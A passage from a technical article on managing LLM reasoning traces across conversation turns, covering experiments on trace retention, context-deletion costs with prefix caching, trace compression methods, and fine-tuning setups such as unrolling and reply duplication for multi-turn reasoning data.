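| Reasoning from a different episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Accurate table of every file's lock and location | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

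The dots made no difference, so length alone doesn't explain the benefit. More surprisingly, Qwen3-8B attempted more than twice as many moves when given the accurate table, and it often moved files that the table listed as locked. Evidently, the model's own reasoning establishes which files are locked and also connects those facts to what the task allows. A stored summary of the facts leaves out that connection.

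In the swap experiment, the researchers made two copies of a history that differed only in whether one log file, never mentioned later, started out locked. They had the model reason about each copy separately, then swapped the reasoning traces. With the reasoning from the locked copy, neither model ever moved the locked file. With the reasoning from the unlocked copy, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, almost the same as when the file was unlocked (45 and 41). When the trace stayed the same, switching the history changed the decision in at most two pairs.

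They repeated the swap with files whose lock the background job had toggled once, so the model had to work out whether each file was currently locked. Qwen3-8B again acted on the foreign trace, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it used its own reasoning. The swap changed little for Qwen3.5-9B, whose own reasoning had tended to keep it from moving these files whether they were locked or not.

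In another control, the researchers changed only the explicit statements about the lock, so that a file described as locked in a trace was now described as unlocked. This changed the decision in only one pair. The models seem to act on the plan at the end of a trace more than on the individual facts in it.

All of these swaps replaced the current trace, the one directly before the command. An old trace that stays in the prompt affects the action less directly, because the model writes new reasoning in between. If an error in the old trace carries over into the new one, the action will probably reflect the error, but these experiments don't measure how often that happens.

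The study covers two small models from one company and one artificial task. The models learned to reason inside think blocks, so the plain-text traces may have been unfamiliar to them, which could make keeping earlier reasoning seem less useful than it is. Most importantly, the models always had the full record of events, and Mouseli and Moayedi point out that old reasoning may matter more when an agent deletes or summarises earlier observations.

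### Information that only the trace holds

Suppose a user asks a model to pick two numbers between 1 and 100, reveal one and keep the other for later. The model picks 37 and 82 in its reasoning and gives 37 in its reply. The user then asks for the other number.

Under preservation, the model can read 82 in the prompt. Under full stripping or stripping at user turns, the prompt contains only the request, the number 37 and the new question. Any other number fits that history as well as 82 does, so the model can't recover its choice by reasoning longer. It will probably name a number anyway, and the user can't tell that the model has only just picked it.

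A model can answer correctly without reading its old trace. If it chose evenly among the remaining 99 numbers, it would pick 82 about once in 99 tries, but a model that tends to pick certain numbers will match more often. With an open model, a tester can change 82 to 59 in the stored trace and ask again. An answer of 59 shows that the model is reading the trace, while a repeated 82 suggests that it tends to pick that number anyway.

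Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, give a general version of this argument. They consider an agent whose reply $y_t$ depends only on the public history $H_{t-1}$ and the latest message $x_t$:

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Suppose such an agent is hosting a game of Hangman and the board shows "_ a _ e". Both "game" and "late" fit the guesses so far, and the player now guesses M. If the secret word is "game", the host must fill in the third letter. If it is "late", the host must report a miss. The agent sees the same transcript in both cases, so it is equally likely to report a miss in either and can't be certain to answer correctly in both. It could avoid this by stating the word publicly, but that would end the game.

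The proof assumes that the secret can differ between games with identical transcripts. An agent that always picked the same word could play consistently without any memory. So, as with the numbers, a model that strongly favours certain words may sometimes seem to remember its secret word.

Baldelli and colleagues had a program play four rounds of Hangman against two gpt-oss and two Qwen3 models, then split the conversation into separate branches. In one branch the program asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others it asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates all fitted the board and included the revealed word. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and rejected the other four. The models passed in 2 to 12 percent of games when their earlier reasoning was discarded and in 82 to 98 percent when it was kept.

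In a second game, the model played a patient with a hidden illness, as it might for a medical student practising diagnosis. Without earlier reasoning, pass rates were between 2 and 26 percent. Keeping it raised them to between 54 and 82 percent for three models, but only to 16 percent for Qwen3-32B, which tended to reveal the illness. A student would be unlikely to notice if the patient's illness changed between questions.

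Without their reasoning traces, the smaller gpt-oss model usually denied every candidate, while the larger one often confirmed several Hangman words in the same game. Baldelli and colleagues also saw failures in the ChatGPT app with GPT-5.1, the Gemini app with Gemini 3, and the Claude app with Claude Sonnet 4.5. More recent models such as GPT-5.6 read old reasoning by default and may do better.

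A model doesn't need its whole reasoning trace to remember a secret. When Baldelli and colleagues gave models a private notepad and made them rewrite it on every turn, the models passed 76 to 100 percent of the Hangman games. The notepad usually held fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the length of the full traces. Four existing memory add-ons reached only 0 to 14 percent because they stored content from the public conversation, which didn't include the secret word.

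Many practical tasks involve a plan that the model never states outside its reasoning. An agent looking for a bug might list three possible causes in its trace and then test one of them. If the trace is removed, the later prompt still shows the test and its result, but not the other two causes unless the agent also wrote them to a file. The model may then think of the same two causes again or of different ones. Ordinary agent work therefore falls between the file-lock task, where the model can reconstruct everything, and Hangman, where it can reconstruct nothing.

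### Keeping traces in open-ended dialogue

Negotiation and persuasion also involve unstated plans, so old reasoning traces might help there. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, tested this with Qwen3.8-Flash in four kinds of simulated conversation. The model had to pursue a private social goal, support someone in distress, persuade a partner to donate part of a $2 payment to charity, or haggle over a second-hand item. Other language models played the partners.

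The paper's main subject is a different method, *Tool-Mediated Interaction* (TMI), which presents the whole conversation to the model as a tool loop. To say something, the model calls a function named "interact", and the other person's answer comes back as the function's result. No new user message arrives, so the entire dialogue counts as a single user turn and all the reasoning traces stay in the prompt. The method requires no training.

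TMI changes both the message format and how the model's old reasoning is treated, so Chen and colleagues added a control that keeps that reasoning in an ordinary conversation. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over three runs.

| Outcome | Ordinary chat, old traces removed | Ordinary chat, old traces kept | TMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social goal score | 8.19 ± 0.12 | 8.01 ± 0.23 | 8.66 ± 0.04 |
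| Emotional support, overall (0 to 4) | 1.69 ± 0.02 | 1.61 ± 0.003 | 1.90 ± 0.003 |
| Donation | $0.68 ± 0.03 | $0.67 ± 0.03 | $0.76 ± 0.02 |
| Buyer's bargaining margin | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.57 ± 0.02 | 0.73 ± 0.01 |

Keeping the traces in ordinary chat lowered three of the four averages and raised one. The differences in social goals and donations are no larger than the variation between runs, so only the drop in emotional support and the gain in bargaining deserve much weight. The bargaining margin is 0 when the price falls halfway between the two sides' targets and 1 when the buyer reaches its target. If the buyer hopes to pay $100 and the seller hopes for $200, a margin of 0.51 means a price of $124.50, and a margin of 0.57 means $121.50. Bargaining may have been the exception because a buyer gains from remembering how far it intended to go on price, but the experiment doesn't establish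 the reason.

Keeping earlier reasoning didn't reliably shorten new reasoning either. The model wrote less per decision in the social and emotional-support conversations and more in the other two. Alibaba Cloud's claim about token savings was about agents, and this result suggests that developers should measure before applying it to chat.

TMI did better than the control on all four outcomes and used 35 to 62 percent fewer reasoning tokens per decision. The model could read its old traces in both conditions, so retention alone can't explain the advantage. Chen and colleagues suggest that habits from training on tool use carry over when a conversation looks like a tool loop. If so, the effect of an old trace depends partly on whether it appears in the kind of context where the model learned to use it. Chen and colleagues also found gains with TMI on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, but they couldn't run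 the same control because that model keeps old reasoning only when tools are in use.

### Earlier output that misleads

Old output can also do harm when it contains a mistake. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, removed or shortened the assistant's side of real conversations and asked four models to continue them. They removed whole replies, not only reasoning traces, so their results are indirect evidence about the traces. Replacing each old reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, as judged by GPT-5. One reason is that 36 percent of the user messages made sense without any history.

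Huang and colleagues use the term *context pollution* for cases where something in an earlier reply spoils a later one. A second model flagged it in about 14 percent of GPT-5.2's replies. In one conversation, a user asked for code using one method, UMAP, and later asked for another, t-SNE. The model kept a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. When the researchers replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in all 96 flagged cases they retested, so length alone was not the cause. Chance probably accounts for a few of these disappearances, since a model won't make the same mistake every time.

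The maths results are the most relevant to the problem of early wrong guesses. When a user reveals a word problem piece by piece, models often guess at missing details and commit to an answer too soon. Accuracy partly recovered when Huang and colleagues hid the models' earlier replies. A reasoning trace may contain more of these guesses than the reply that follows it, but it may also contain doubts that the reply leaves out, so it's hard to predict whether keeping traces would make the problem worse.

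### When to keep old traces

A developer can start by asking whether a careful reader could work out everything the next step requires from the visible history. If the reader couldn't, because the model made a private choice or formed a plan it never stated, the developer has to keep the trace or put the information somewhere else the model can read. If the visible history is enough, new reasoning can mostly replace the old trace in a short task. The case for keeping traces is stronger in longer episodes, and stronger still if the model acts on some steps without reasoning first.

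The case for keeping earlier reasoning is weaker when facts change often or when the model tends to guess before it has enough information. In the file-lock task, having the model reason again after each event helped more than any choice about what to do with its earlier reasoning. An early wrong guess is harder to correct because it may also appear in the visible reply, and removing the reasoning trace would leave it there.

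## Removing part of the reasoning history to save context

In a long chat, old reasoning traces soon take up more space than everything else. For example, a chat might have 20 user turns, with 50 tokens in each user message, 800 in each trace and 150 in each reply. If every trace is kept, the prompt for the last reply contains 19 complete turns and the new message, or 19,050 tokens. If old traces are removed at each new user turn, each earlier turn shrinks to 200 tokens and the prompt to 3,850. Over the whole conversation, the model processes 191,000 input tokens with the old traces and 39,000 without them.

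The shorter prompt can still cost more if deletion breaks the prefix cache or leads the model to repeat reasoning or tool calls.

### How deletion affects the bill

*The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a cached input token costs a tenth as much as a new input token, and an output token five times as much. At these prices, writing one token costs as much as rereading fifty cached ones. Providers actually charge between 5 and 50 percent of the full input price for cached tokens.

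Suppose a developer keeps every trace in the chat above and then deletes all 19 just before the last reply. The first trace came right after the first user message, so the server can reuse only that message's 50 tokens and must process the other 3,800 as new. The input costs as much as 3,805 new tokens. It would have cost as much as 1,950 if the developer had kept the traces and everything but the last message had been cached. Each later request costs 1,520 less because of the deletion, so the savings exceed the extra cost after two more requests.

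More generally, let $D$ be the number of tokens deleted, $S$ the number of cached tokens after the first deletion that the server must now reprocess, and $c$ the price of a cached token relative to a new one. Deletion costs an extra $(1-c)S$ once and saves $cD$ on every request, including the current one. It lowers the input bill only if the number of requests $N$ still to come, counting the current one, satisfies

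$$N > \frac{(1-c)\,S}{c\,D}$$

With $c = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $9S/D$. In the chat, $S$ is 3,750 and $D$ is 15,200, so three requests are enough. Agents often need more requests because their tool results can be much longer than their reasoning. If 8,000 tokens of other material follow an 800-token trace, deleting the trace produces a net saving only after more than 90 requests.

In a plain chat, stripping old traces at each user turn from the start makes input cheaper, because each new message removes only the latest trace and the server reprocesses only the short reply after it. Input for the whole 20-turn chat costs as much as 7,365 new tokens, compared with 20,000 if the traces are kept. That difference equals the price of only about 2,500 output tokens, so stripping costs more overall if it makes each later trace more than 133 tokens longer, or about 17 percent. In the file-lock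 experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote more than twice as much reasoning per step without its old traces.

### Deleting history from coding agents

Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues measured these effects with two coding agents, Mini-SWE-agent and Trae agent, both running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agents tried to fix 100 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. As they worked, a program deleted 25 to 100 percent of their earlier reasoning, their tool output, or entire steps, either immediately or two steps later. The researchers ran 42 evaluations for each timing.

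Immediate deletion significantly reduced the number of solved tasks in 19 of the 42 evaluations, while delayed deletion did so in 5. Deleting reasoning usually had no detectable effect, but deleting tool output did more harm. With only 100 tasks per evaluation, a loss of a few tasks could easily go undetected.

Delayed deletion reduced the estimated cost in 26 of 42 evaluations when every input token had the same price. With the cache discount, it never reduced the cost and significantly increased it in 26 evaluations. Some of the extra cost came from agents rereading material after the program deleted tool output. The share of file reads that were repeats rose to as much as 7.5 times its usual level.

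The program deleted a little at a time as the agent worked, so the server repeatedly had to reprocess recent history. By the formula above, one large deletion would require less reprocessing than many small ones, but Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues did not test this.

### Removing the most predictable reasoning

A more selective approach keeps part of each trace. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, September 2026) proposes one such method, ICLR (Interaction Aware Compression for Long Horizon Reasoning). DeepSeek V4 Flash acts as the agent, and a separate Qwen3.5 9B model with frozen parameters scores its reasoning.

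After each step, a program splits the new trace into blocks at blank lines. The scorer reads the task, the tool definitions and the history so far, and produces a probability $p(v)$ for every possible token $v$ at each position in the trace. The program computes the entropy $h_t$ at each position $t$ and averages it over the block $B$:

$$h_t = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v) \qquad H(B) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} h_t$$

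Entropy is 0 if the scorer assigns all the probability to one next token and 1 bit if it splits the probability equally between two. The program ranks the blocks by average entropy and replaces the lowest 80 percent, rounded down to a whole number of blocks, with a short placeholder. It doesn't change actions, tool calls or results. The deletion is permanent, so every later request contains the shortened trace. If the scorer's input would exceed 42,000 tokens, the program doesn't shorten that step's trace, so traces late in a long task may remain complete.

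Predictable text should add little to what is already in the history. Wang and colleagues prove that the information a block adds about any later outcome is at most the block's entropy given the text before it. But the proof concerns the true entropy of the whole block, while the method uses a per-token average computed with a different model. That average can be low even when one token is important. In the earlier example, the model privately chose 82 from the 99 remaining numbers, which carries about 6.6 bits. In a block of 40 otherwise predictable tokens, that averages less than 0.2 bits per token, so the program might delete the block.

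On the 260 tasks of WorkBuddyBench, average reward rose from 0.699 to 0.718. Input tokens fell by 25.5 percent, output tokens by 14.4 percent and tokens read from the cache by 33.3 percent. Results varied by task type.

| Domain | Tasks | Reward, full history | Reward, ICLR | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80 | 0.770 | 0.706 | +6.4% |
| Office | 50 | 0.818 | 0.776 | −2.5% |
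| Security | 60 | 0.478 | 0.707 | −35.2% |
| Web | 70 | 0.721 | 0.699 | −37.2% |
| All | 260 | 0.699 | 0.718 | −25.5% |

The whole gain came from the security tasks. On the other 200 tasks, average reward fell from 0.765 to 0.721. Wang and colleagues give no confidence interval for the difference in reward, only how many tasks ICLR did better on (102), the same on (76) or worse on (82). If ICLR were equally likely to do better or worse on each task that wasn't a tie, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in six. The result is therefore weak evidence of any improvement, and for coding it suggests that ICLR does worse, with lower reward and more tokens.

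### Random deletion and deletion of everything

Wang and colleagues compared ICLR with simpler deletions on 80 of the tasks.

| Treatment of old reasoning | Average reward | Input tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.627 | – |
| ICLR | 0.738 | 17.0% |
| ICLR, with a scorer that sees only the current trace | 0.711 | 67.9% |
| Delete everything | 0.718 | 63.6% |
| Delete a random 5% of tokens | 0.680 | 53.7% |
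| Delete a random 10% | 0.676 | 60.5% |
| Delete a random 20% | 0.676 | 44.0% |
| Delete a random 40% | 0.676 | 51.2% |

ICLR scored 0.02 higher than deleting all old reasoning but saved only about a quarter as much input. Based on these figures, deletion, the simpler method, seems better for a developer who mainly wants shorter prompts.

The savings are not proportional to the amount deleted. Wang and colleagues attribute this to *trajectory amplification*, in which a small deletion changes the agent's next action, which changes the result it gets back and everything it does afterwards. That can happen, but it seems unlikely to explain why randomly deleting 5 percent of the reasoning cut input by half. The same deletion also raised the security score from 0.44 to 0.64, and every other form of deletion raised it by at least 0.17. Perhaps the run with the full history went badly. The agent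 sampled its outputs at temperature 1, so two runs of the same setup can differ a lot, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs of the unmodified agent. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues ran each of their unmodified agents five times to account for this variation.

On a different set of 40 tasks, ICLR used 6.9 percent more tokens than keeping the full history, so whether it saves tokens depends on the tasks.

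### When a trace becomes replaceable

Wang and colleagues argue that a trace matters as long as it is the only record of a conclusion the agent needs. Once the agent has written the conclusion into code or a file, or a tool result has confirmed it, the trace becomes easier to replace.

Wang and colleagues examined 265 points between steps, taken from 31 tasks. At 52 of these points, some plan, constraint or conclusion existed only in the reasoning. The agent later worked something out again, reasoned further or changed its plan in 67.3 percent of those cases, compared with 36.2 percent of the others. The researchers call this later behaviour a "risk", but it is not the same as failure, since tasks often need further reasoning. Hard tasks may also produce both more replanning and more conclusions that appear only in the reasoning. Between points in the same task, the difference was 19.75 percentage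 points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.00 to 37.05.

The controlled tests are more direct but very small. In one office task, the agent scored 0.872 both with all its reasoning and with only the latest trace. Deleting only the latest trace reduced the score to 0.760. In another test, the agent had already saved the relevant code to disk, and clearing its reasoning left the score at 0.759. But the recorded amount of new reasoning rose from 1,289 to 3,222. If those are tokens, the extra output costs about as much as rereading 97,000 cached tokens, so keeping a trace can save money even when removing it doesn't lower the score.

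The same applies to tool results. When the agent could see an earlier error message, it immediately edited the file in all nine runs. When the message was hidden, it ran another command in all nine runs and got the same error.

### What the probing and patching experiments measure

Wang and colleagues also looked inside the frozen Qwen model for signs that old reasoning would be needed again, although a different model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had done the tasks.

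In the probing experiment, Qwen read the context at each of the 265 points, and a linear classifier used Qwen's activations to predict whether the agent would later rederive something, reason further or replan. On tasks that were not in its training data, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.844, which is the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing would give 0.5. The context therefore contains clues to what the agent will do next, but these could be as simple as how far the task has progressed. The result does not establish that DeepSeek represents its own future need for a trace.

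In the patching experiment, Qwen processed 47 contexts from eight tasks, with and without the old reasoning. The researchers took the activations at the last position of the full version and inserted them at the same place in the shortened one, one layer at a time. They then measured how much of the original next-token distribution came back:

$$\text{Repair}(l) = 1 - \frac{D_{KL}(P_{\text{full}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched at layer } l})}{D_{KL}(P_{\text{full}} \,\|\, P_{\text{deleted}})}$$

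Here $D_{KL}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Repair was 0.047 at layer 4, 0.459 at layer 20 and 0.978 at layer 31. It must be 1 at layer 32, the last layer, because the output depends only on the activations inserted there.

Old reasoning evidently affects Qwen's next-token prediction. Patching repaired more towards the last layer, but this is less informative because late activations largely determine the output, whatever caused the change. Even at layer 4, where patching repaired almost nothing, the most likely next token matched the full version in 68 percent of cases. The experiment did not measure whether a changed token leads to a different action or a lower score, and it did not intervene on the acting agent.

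### Clearing and summarising through a provider

Most of the template and interface settings in the earlier sections keep or remove all reasoning from previous user turns. Anthropic offers a setting that keeps the thinking from only the last $N$ assistant turns. This setting has no token threshold, but a separate setting in Anthropic's context editing clears old tool results once the input passes a threshold, 100,000 tokens by default. That second setting also has a minimum amount to clear, `clear_at_least`, so that the server doesn't break the cache for a small saving.

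The thinking setting has two drawbacks. If $N$ stays fixed, each new turn drops the reasoning from another old turn and breaks the cache again. Because Anthropic counts a whole tool loop as one turn, the setting also cannot remove reasoning from a request the agent is still working on.

A developer can instead have the client clear thinking in batches. On models that check whether the history has changed, Anthropic allows clients to remove every thinking block before some point, but removing a block from the middle invalidates all the later blocks. The client can therefore wait until the prompt reaches a chosen size, delete all the thinking before a certain turn, and keep that boundary until the next deletion.

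In March 2026, Anthropic used its thinking setting in Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code was supposed to clear old thinking once, when a user returned after an hour without activity. By then the session's cache had expired, so the server would have to process the entire history again anyway. Deleting old thinking at that point caused no extra processing and spared the server from processing the deleted tokens. InfoQ (2026) reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, a session with 900,000 tokens in context.

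According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug made Claude Code remove earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Users found Claude forgetful, repetitive, and odd in its choice of tools. Each request also missed the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic had also lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort that month, so the complaints don't isolate the effect of losing the reasoning.

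For most long conversations, Anthropic recommends *compaction*, which replaces old history with a summary. Anthropic's server can write the summary in the background, follow the developer's instructions about what to include, and keep the most recent turns word for word. A client can also summarise the whole session into one message and start again from that, without any earlier thinking. Anthropic trains Claude on long tasks this way and says it works about as well as more elaborate schemes for most workloads. Developers of other models need to test it themselves. In the 40-task comparison by Wang and colleagues, periodic summaries scored 0.702 at one interval and 0.605 at a shorter one, compared with 0.675 for the full history. Both summary settings used more tokens than the full history.

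### A procedure for deleting reasoning

Before deleting anything, the agent should save what exists only in its reasoning to a file or another place it can read later. This includes the current plan, private choices, constraints it has discovered, and explanations it has ruled out, with the reasons. In the file-lock experiment, an accurate table of facts was not enough to stop Qwen3-8B from moving locked files, so the note should also state what each fact means for the next action. "Do not move beta.log, locked as of step 6" is better than "beta.log: locked", and the step number helps the agent recognise an outdated note. Anthropic's memory tool supports this kind of note, and Claude receives a warning to save important information as the context approaches the threshold for clearing.

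The end of a subtask is a good time to delete reasoning. *MemoBrain* (2026), a memory system for agents, replaces the reasoning behind a subtask with a summary once the agent has found what it was looking for or established that it isn't there. The agent should keep at least its latest reasoning trace, preferably the last two, and should not delete reasoning while a tool call is waiting for its result. Deleting in large batches is also cheaper, either when the cache has expired or when enough requests remain to recover the cost. An agent that is about to run out of context has to delete regardless of cost.

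Information that may seem no longer needed can become useful again. *SideQuest* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) describes a research agent that finds a conference's dates on a web page, doesn't need the page while it looks up public holidays, and then needs it again to cite its sources. The application should therefore keep the full history outside the prompt, where the agent can retrieve it.

The application should log the following for every request.

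| What to log | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Number and position of deleted tokens | A deletion that repeats when it should happen once |
| New and cached input tokens | A broken cache |
| Length of the new trace | Reasoning that the model has to redo |
| Tool calls that repeat earlier ones | Results or decisions the agent has lost |
| Requests per task and final success | Costs that token counts for single requests miss |

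Anthropic's responses report how many thinking turns and input tokens each edit cleared, so logging those fields would expose a fault like the one in Claude Code. Developers should compare the logs with several runs on the full history, separately for each kind of task, because an overall average can hide a drop in performance like the one on Wang and colleagues' coding tasks.

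## Preparing supervised fine-tuning examples from multi-turn reasoning data

When fine-tuning a chat model that does not reason, a developer can train on all the replies in a conversation in one pass. The loss mask selects the replies as targets, and each reply follows the same history it would have in use. This doesn't work for a reasoning model whose template strips old traces at each new user message. A reply needs its trace before it when it is a training target, but the trace must be gone when the reply serves as history for a target after the next user message, so no ordinary rendering of the whole conversation meets both conditions.

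In the previous section's 20-turn chat, each turn had a 50-token message, an 800-token trace and a 150-token reply. If the developer keeps every trace, the last turn has 19,000 tokens of history in training but only 3,800 when the model is in use. A template that strips old traces gives the last turn the right history, but it removes 19 of the 20 traces, so the model can't learn from them. The first 19 replies then come straight after the user's messages, as if the model had answered without thinking.

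Leaving every trace in is the easier mistake to overlook because nothing is missing from the data. If trace 12 repeats a calculation from trace 11, and trace 11 is still in the context, the model can lower its loss by copying the calculation. It won't be able to do that once deployed, when trace 11 is no longer there. Goru and colleagues add that the extra tokens shift the position of everything after them, which could make the model worse, though they do not measure by how much.

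### The loss with and without earlier traces

Let $h_i$ be the user's message in turn $i$, $t_i$ the trace and $r_i$ the reply, in a conversation of $N$ turns. For a model whose template strips at user turns, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strip}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(t_i, r_i \mid h_1, r_1, \dots, h_{i-1}, r_{i-1}, h_i)$$

For a model that keeps all its traces, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(t_i, r_i \mid h_1, t_1, r_1, \dots, h_{i-1}, t_{i-1}, r_{i-1}, h_i)$$

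The targets are identical in both cases and total 19,000 tokens in the 20-turn chat. Each term splits into $\log P(t_i \mid \dots) + \log P(r_i \mid \dots, t_i)$, so the model always predicts a reply with that reply's own trace in its context. The two cases differ only in whether the context also includes traces from earlier turns.

With tools, the target in turn $i$ becomes all the traces, tool calls and replies of that user turn, and the tool results between them are context. If an agent's transcript contains only one user message, $N$ is 1 and the two losses are equal, so an ordinary single pass is correct as long as the template recognises the tool results. But full stripping removes each trace at the next step, so every step needs its own term in the sum, even within one user turn.

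An ordinary pass over the full transcript computes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$. Computing $\mathcal{L}_{\text{strip}}$ takes more work.

### Training on one turn at a time

The simplest method is to train on the last turn only. According to XTuner's *Chat Template Description*, this open-source training tool does so for gpt-oss by deleting every reasoning trace except the last and computing the loss only on the final assistant message. For a plain chat, this leaves the same context the model would have at inference. In a tool loop, though, applying the rule literally would also delete earlier traces from the current user turn, which gpt-oss can read in use. The method also wastes data, since in the 20-turn chat the model processes 4,800 tokens but learns from only 950, or 5 percent of the available targets.

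*Unrolling* recovers the other targets by splitting the conversation into one example per user turn. Example $i$ contains the earlier messages and replies without their traces, then message $i$, trace $i$ and reply $i$, with loss only on trace $i$ and reply $i$. The 20 examples range from 1,000 to 4,800 tokens and total 58,000. A user, hr0nix, asked about this problem on Qwen3's Hugging Face page (*The correct way of fine-tuning on multi-turn trajectories*) and was also told to split the conversation.

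The developer has to turn off loss on the history. Otherwise the model trains on reply 1 in all 20 examples, and in 19 of them the trace that led to it is missing. The developer should also set aside whole conversations for validation before unrolling. If examples from one conversation end up on both sides of the split, the model will have trained on replies that appear in the validation prompts.

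Fireworks AI unrolls a conversation into training examples at user messages, not at every assistant message. Its documentation describes a conversation with a plain answer A1, then a new user message, a tool call A2 and a final answer A3. One training example has A1 as its target. The other drops A1's reasoning trace from the history and has A2 and A3 as its targets, with both of their traces kept. Because unrolling repeats the history, a customer's job can process more tokens than the uploaded dataset contains.

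For DPO and ORPO, which train on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, Fireworks AI renders each side of a pair as a single example instead of unrolling it. That should be fine if the two sides differ only in the last user turn, as they usually do. If they differ earlier, a template that strips old traces will delete the reasoning behind the earlier differences.

JetBrains combined unrolling with last-turn loss for its open-weight coding model Mellum 2. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions trained from the same checkpoint and data mix. For the version that answers directly, JetBrains applied loss to every reply and discarded any reasoning in the data. For the thinking version, it applied loss only to the last assistant turn and its reasoning trace. It made up to five examples from each conversation by moving this target to different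 assistant turns, and left out conversations without any trace.

The cap of five limits both training compute and the number of targets covered. It would use at most a quarter of the targets in the 20-turn chat, and agent transcripts often have far more than 20 assistant messages. The thinking run used about 167 billion training tokens and the direct-answer run about 47 billion, but some of the difference comes from the traces themselves, so it does not show how many tokens unrolling adds. Kojic and colleagues also describe a data format with one reasoning field per example, for the final assistant message. In a tool loop, the model would then train without the traces from earlier steps, which amounts to full stripping.

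### Duplicating each reply

Unrolling makes the model process the first user message 20 times. In *One-Pass to Reason*, the published version of their earlier paper, Goru, Mehta and Jain (2025) avoid this by putting the whole conversation in one sequence with two copies of each reply. The *output copy* $r_i^{\text{out}}$ is the training target and has access to its trace. The *context copy* $r_i^{\text{in}}$ serves as history for later turns and has no access to the trace.

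Two settings make this work. An *attention mask* specifies which earlier tokens the model can use when it processes each token. *Position IDs* are numbers that mark each token's position, and a developer can assign them freely, so two stretches of text can share the same IDs. The table applies the rules to the first two turns of the example chat. Every token can also use the tokens before it in its own part.

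| Part of turn $i$ | What it can attend to | Positions, turn 1 | Positions, turn 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message $h_i$ | Earlier messages and context copies | 0–49 | 200–249 | No |
| Trace $t_i$ | The same, plus $h_i$ | 50–849 | 250–1,049 | Yes |
| Output copy $r_i^{\text{out}}$ | The same, plus $h_i$ and $t_i$ | 850–999 | 1,050–1,199 | Yes |
| Context copy $r_i^{\text{in}}$ | Earlier messages and context copies, plus $h_i$ | 50–199 | 250–399 | No |

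The position IDs of the trace and the context copy both start right after those of the user's message. The output copy's IDs continue from the trace, and the next message's IDs continue from the context copy. Message 2 therefore begins at position 200, as it would in a real prompt without trace 1, although 1,150 tokens precede it in the training sequence.

Goru and colleagues prove that the loss from this single pass equals the sum of the losses from $N$ separate passes. The model predicts each target from the same tokens, at the same positions, as in the target's own unrolled example, so it computes the same probability.

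The proof assumes that the output depends only on attention, positions and the input tokens. Some newer models also have recurrent layers, which carry a running summary along the sequence and are not affected by the attention mask, so a trace would leak into later turns. Sliding-window attention also needs care. In Mellum 2, three of every four layers attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens. If the software measures that window by place in the sequence instead of by position ID, masked traces and duplicate replies will take up most of it.

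The order of the copies also matters. In Goru and colleagues' mask algorithm, the context copy comes before the output copy. Trainers usually make each token the target for the token directly before it, so the last token of the context copy is trained to predict the first token of the output copy. Because the context copy has no access to the trace, this one label is wrong unless the developer sets it by hand. Putting the output copy directly after the trace should avoid the problem.

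Goru and colleagues' notation has one trace and one reply per turn. With tools, every tool call, tool result and reply in a user turn needs two copies, because the model processes it once with the turn's traces in context and once without them. The traces need only one copy, because they are left out of the context for later turns. Duplicating an 8,000-token tool result adds 8,000 tokens to the example, but unrolling would repeat the result in every later example.

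### What the methods cost

For equal turns with lengths $h$, $t$ and $r$, the number of training tokens is

$$\text{unrolled: } N(h+t+r) + \tfrac{N(N-1)}{2}(h+r) \qquad \text{duplicated: } N(h+t+2r) \qquad \text{preserved: } N(h+t+r)$$

The formula in the first version of Goru and colleagues' paper counted the trace twice instead of the reply, which gives 36,000 tokens for the example chat. The published version has the formula above, which gives 23,000. The last column of the table gives the number of token pairs that attention has to compare.

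| Method | Training tokens | Target tokens | Attention pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last turn only | 4,800 | 950 | 12 million |
| Unrolled | 58,000 | 19,000 | 97 million |
| Duplicated | 23,000 | 19,000 | 54 million |
| Preserved, one example | 20,000 | 19,000 | 200 million |

Preservation has the fewest tokens of the three complete methods but the most attention pairs, because every token can attend to all the earlier traces. Duplication reaches the low figure only if the software skips masked pairs. If it computes them and discards the results, the total is about 265 million pairs. At these lengths, most of the computation in a model with several billion parameters is per token rather than per pair, so the token count is the better guide to training time.

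This also helps explain why the measured gains are smaller than the theoretical ones. Goru and colleagues calculate that duplication reduces the growth in computation from $N^3$ to $N^2$, but the calculation counts only attention and assumes very long sequences. Their test data were 8,797 mathematics tutoring conversations of 1 to 16 turns, mostly 5 to 7. They fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on eight H100 processors and measured how many conversations each method processed per second. All runs in the table used *packing*, which puts several short examples into one sequence.

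| Model | Unrolled, FlashAttention 2 | Unrolled, FlexAttention | Duplicated, FlexAttention | Peak memory, unrolled and duplicated |
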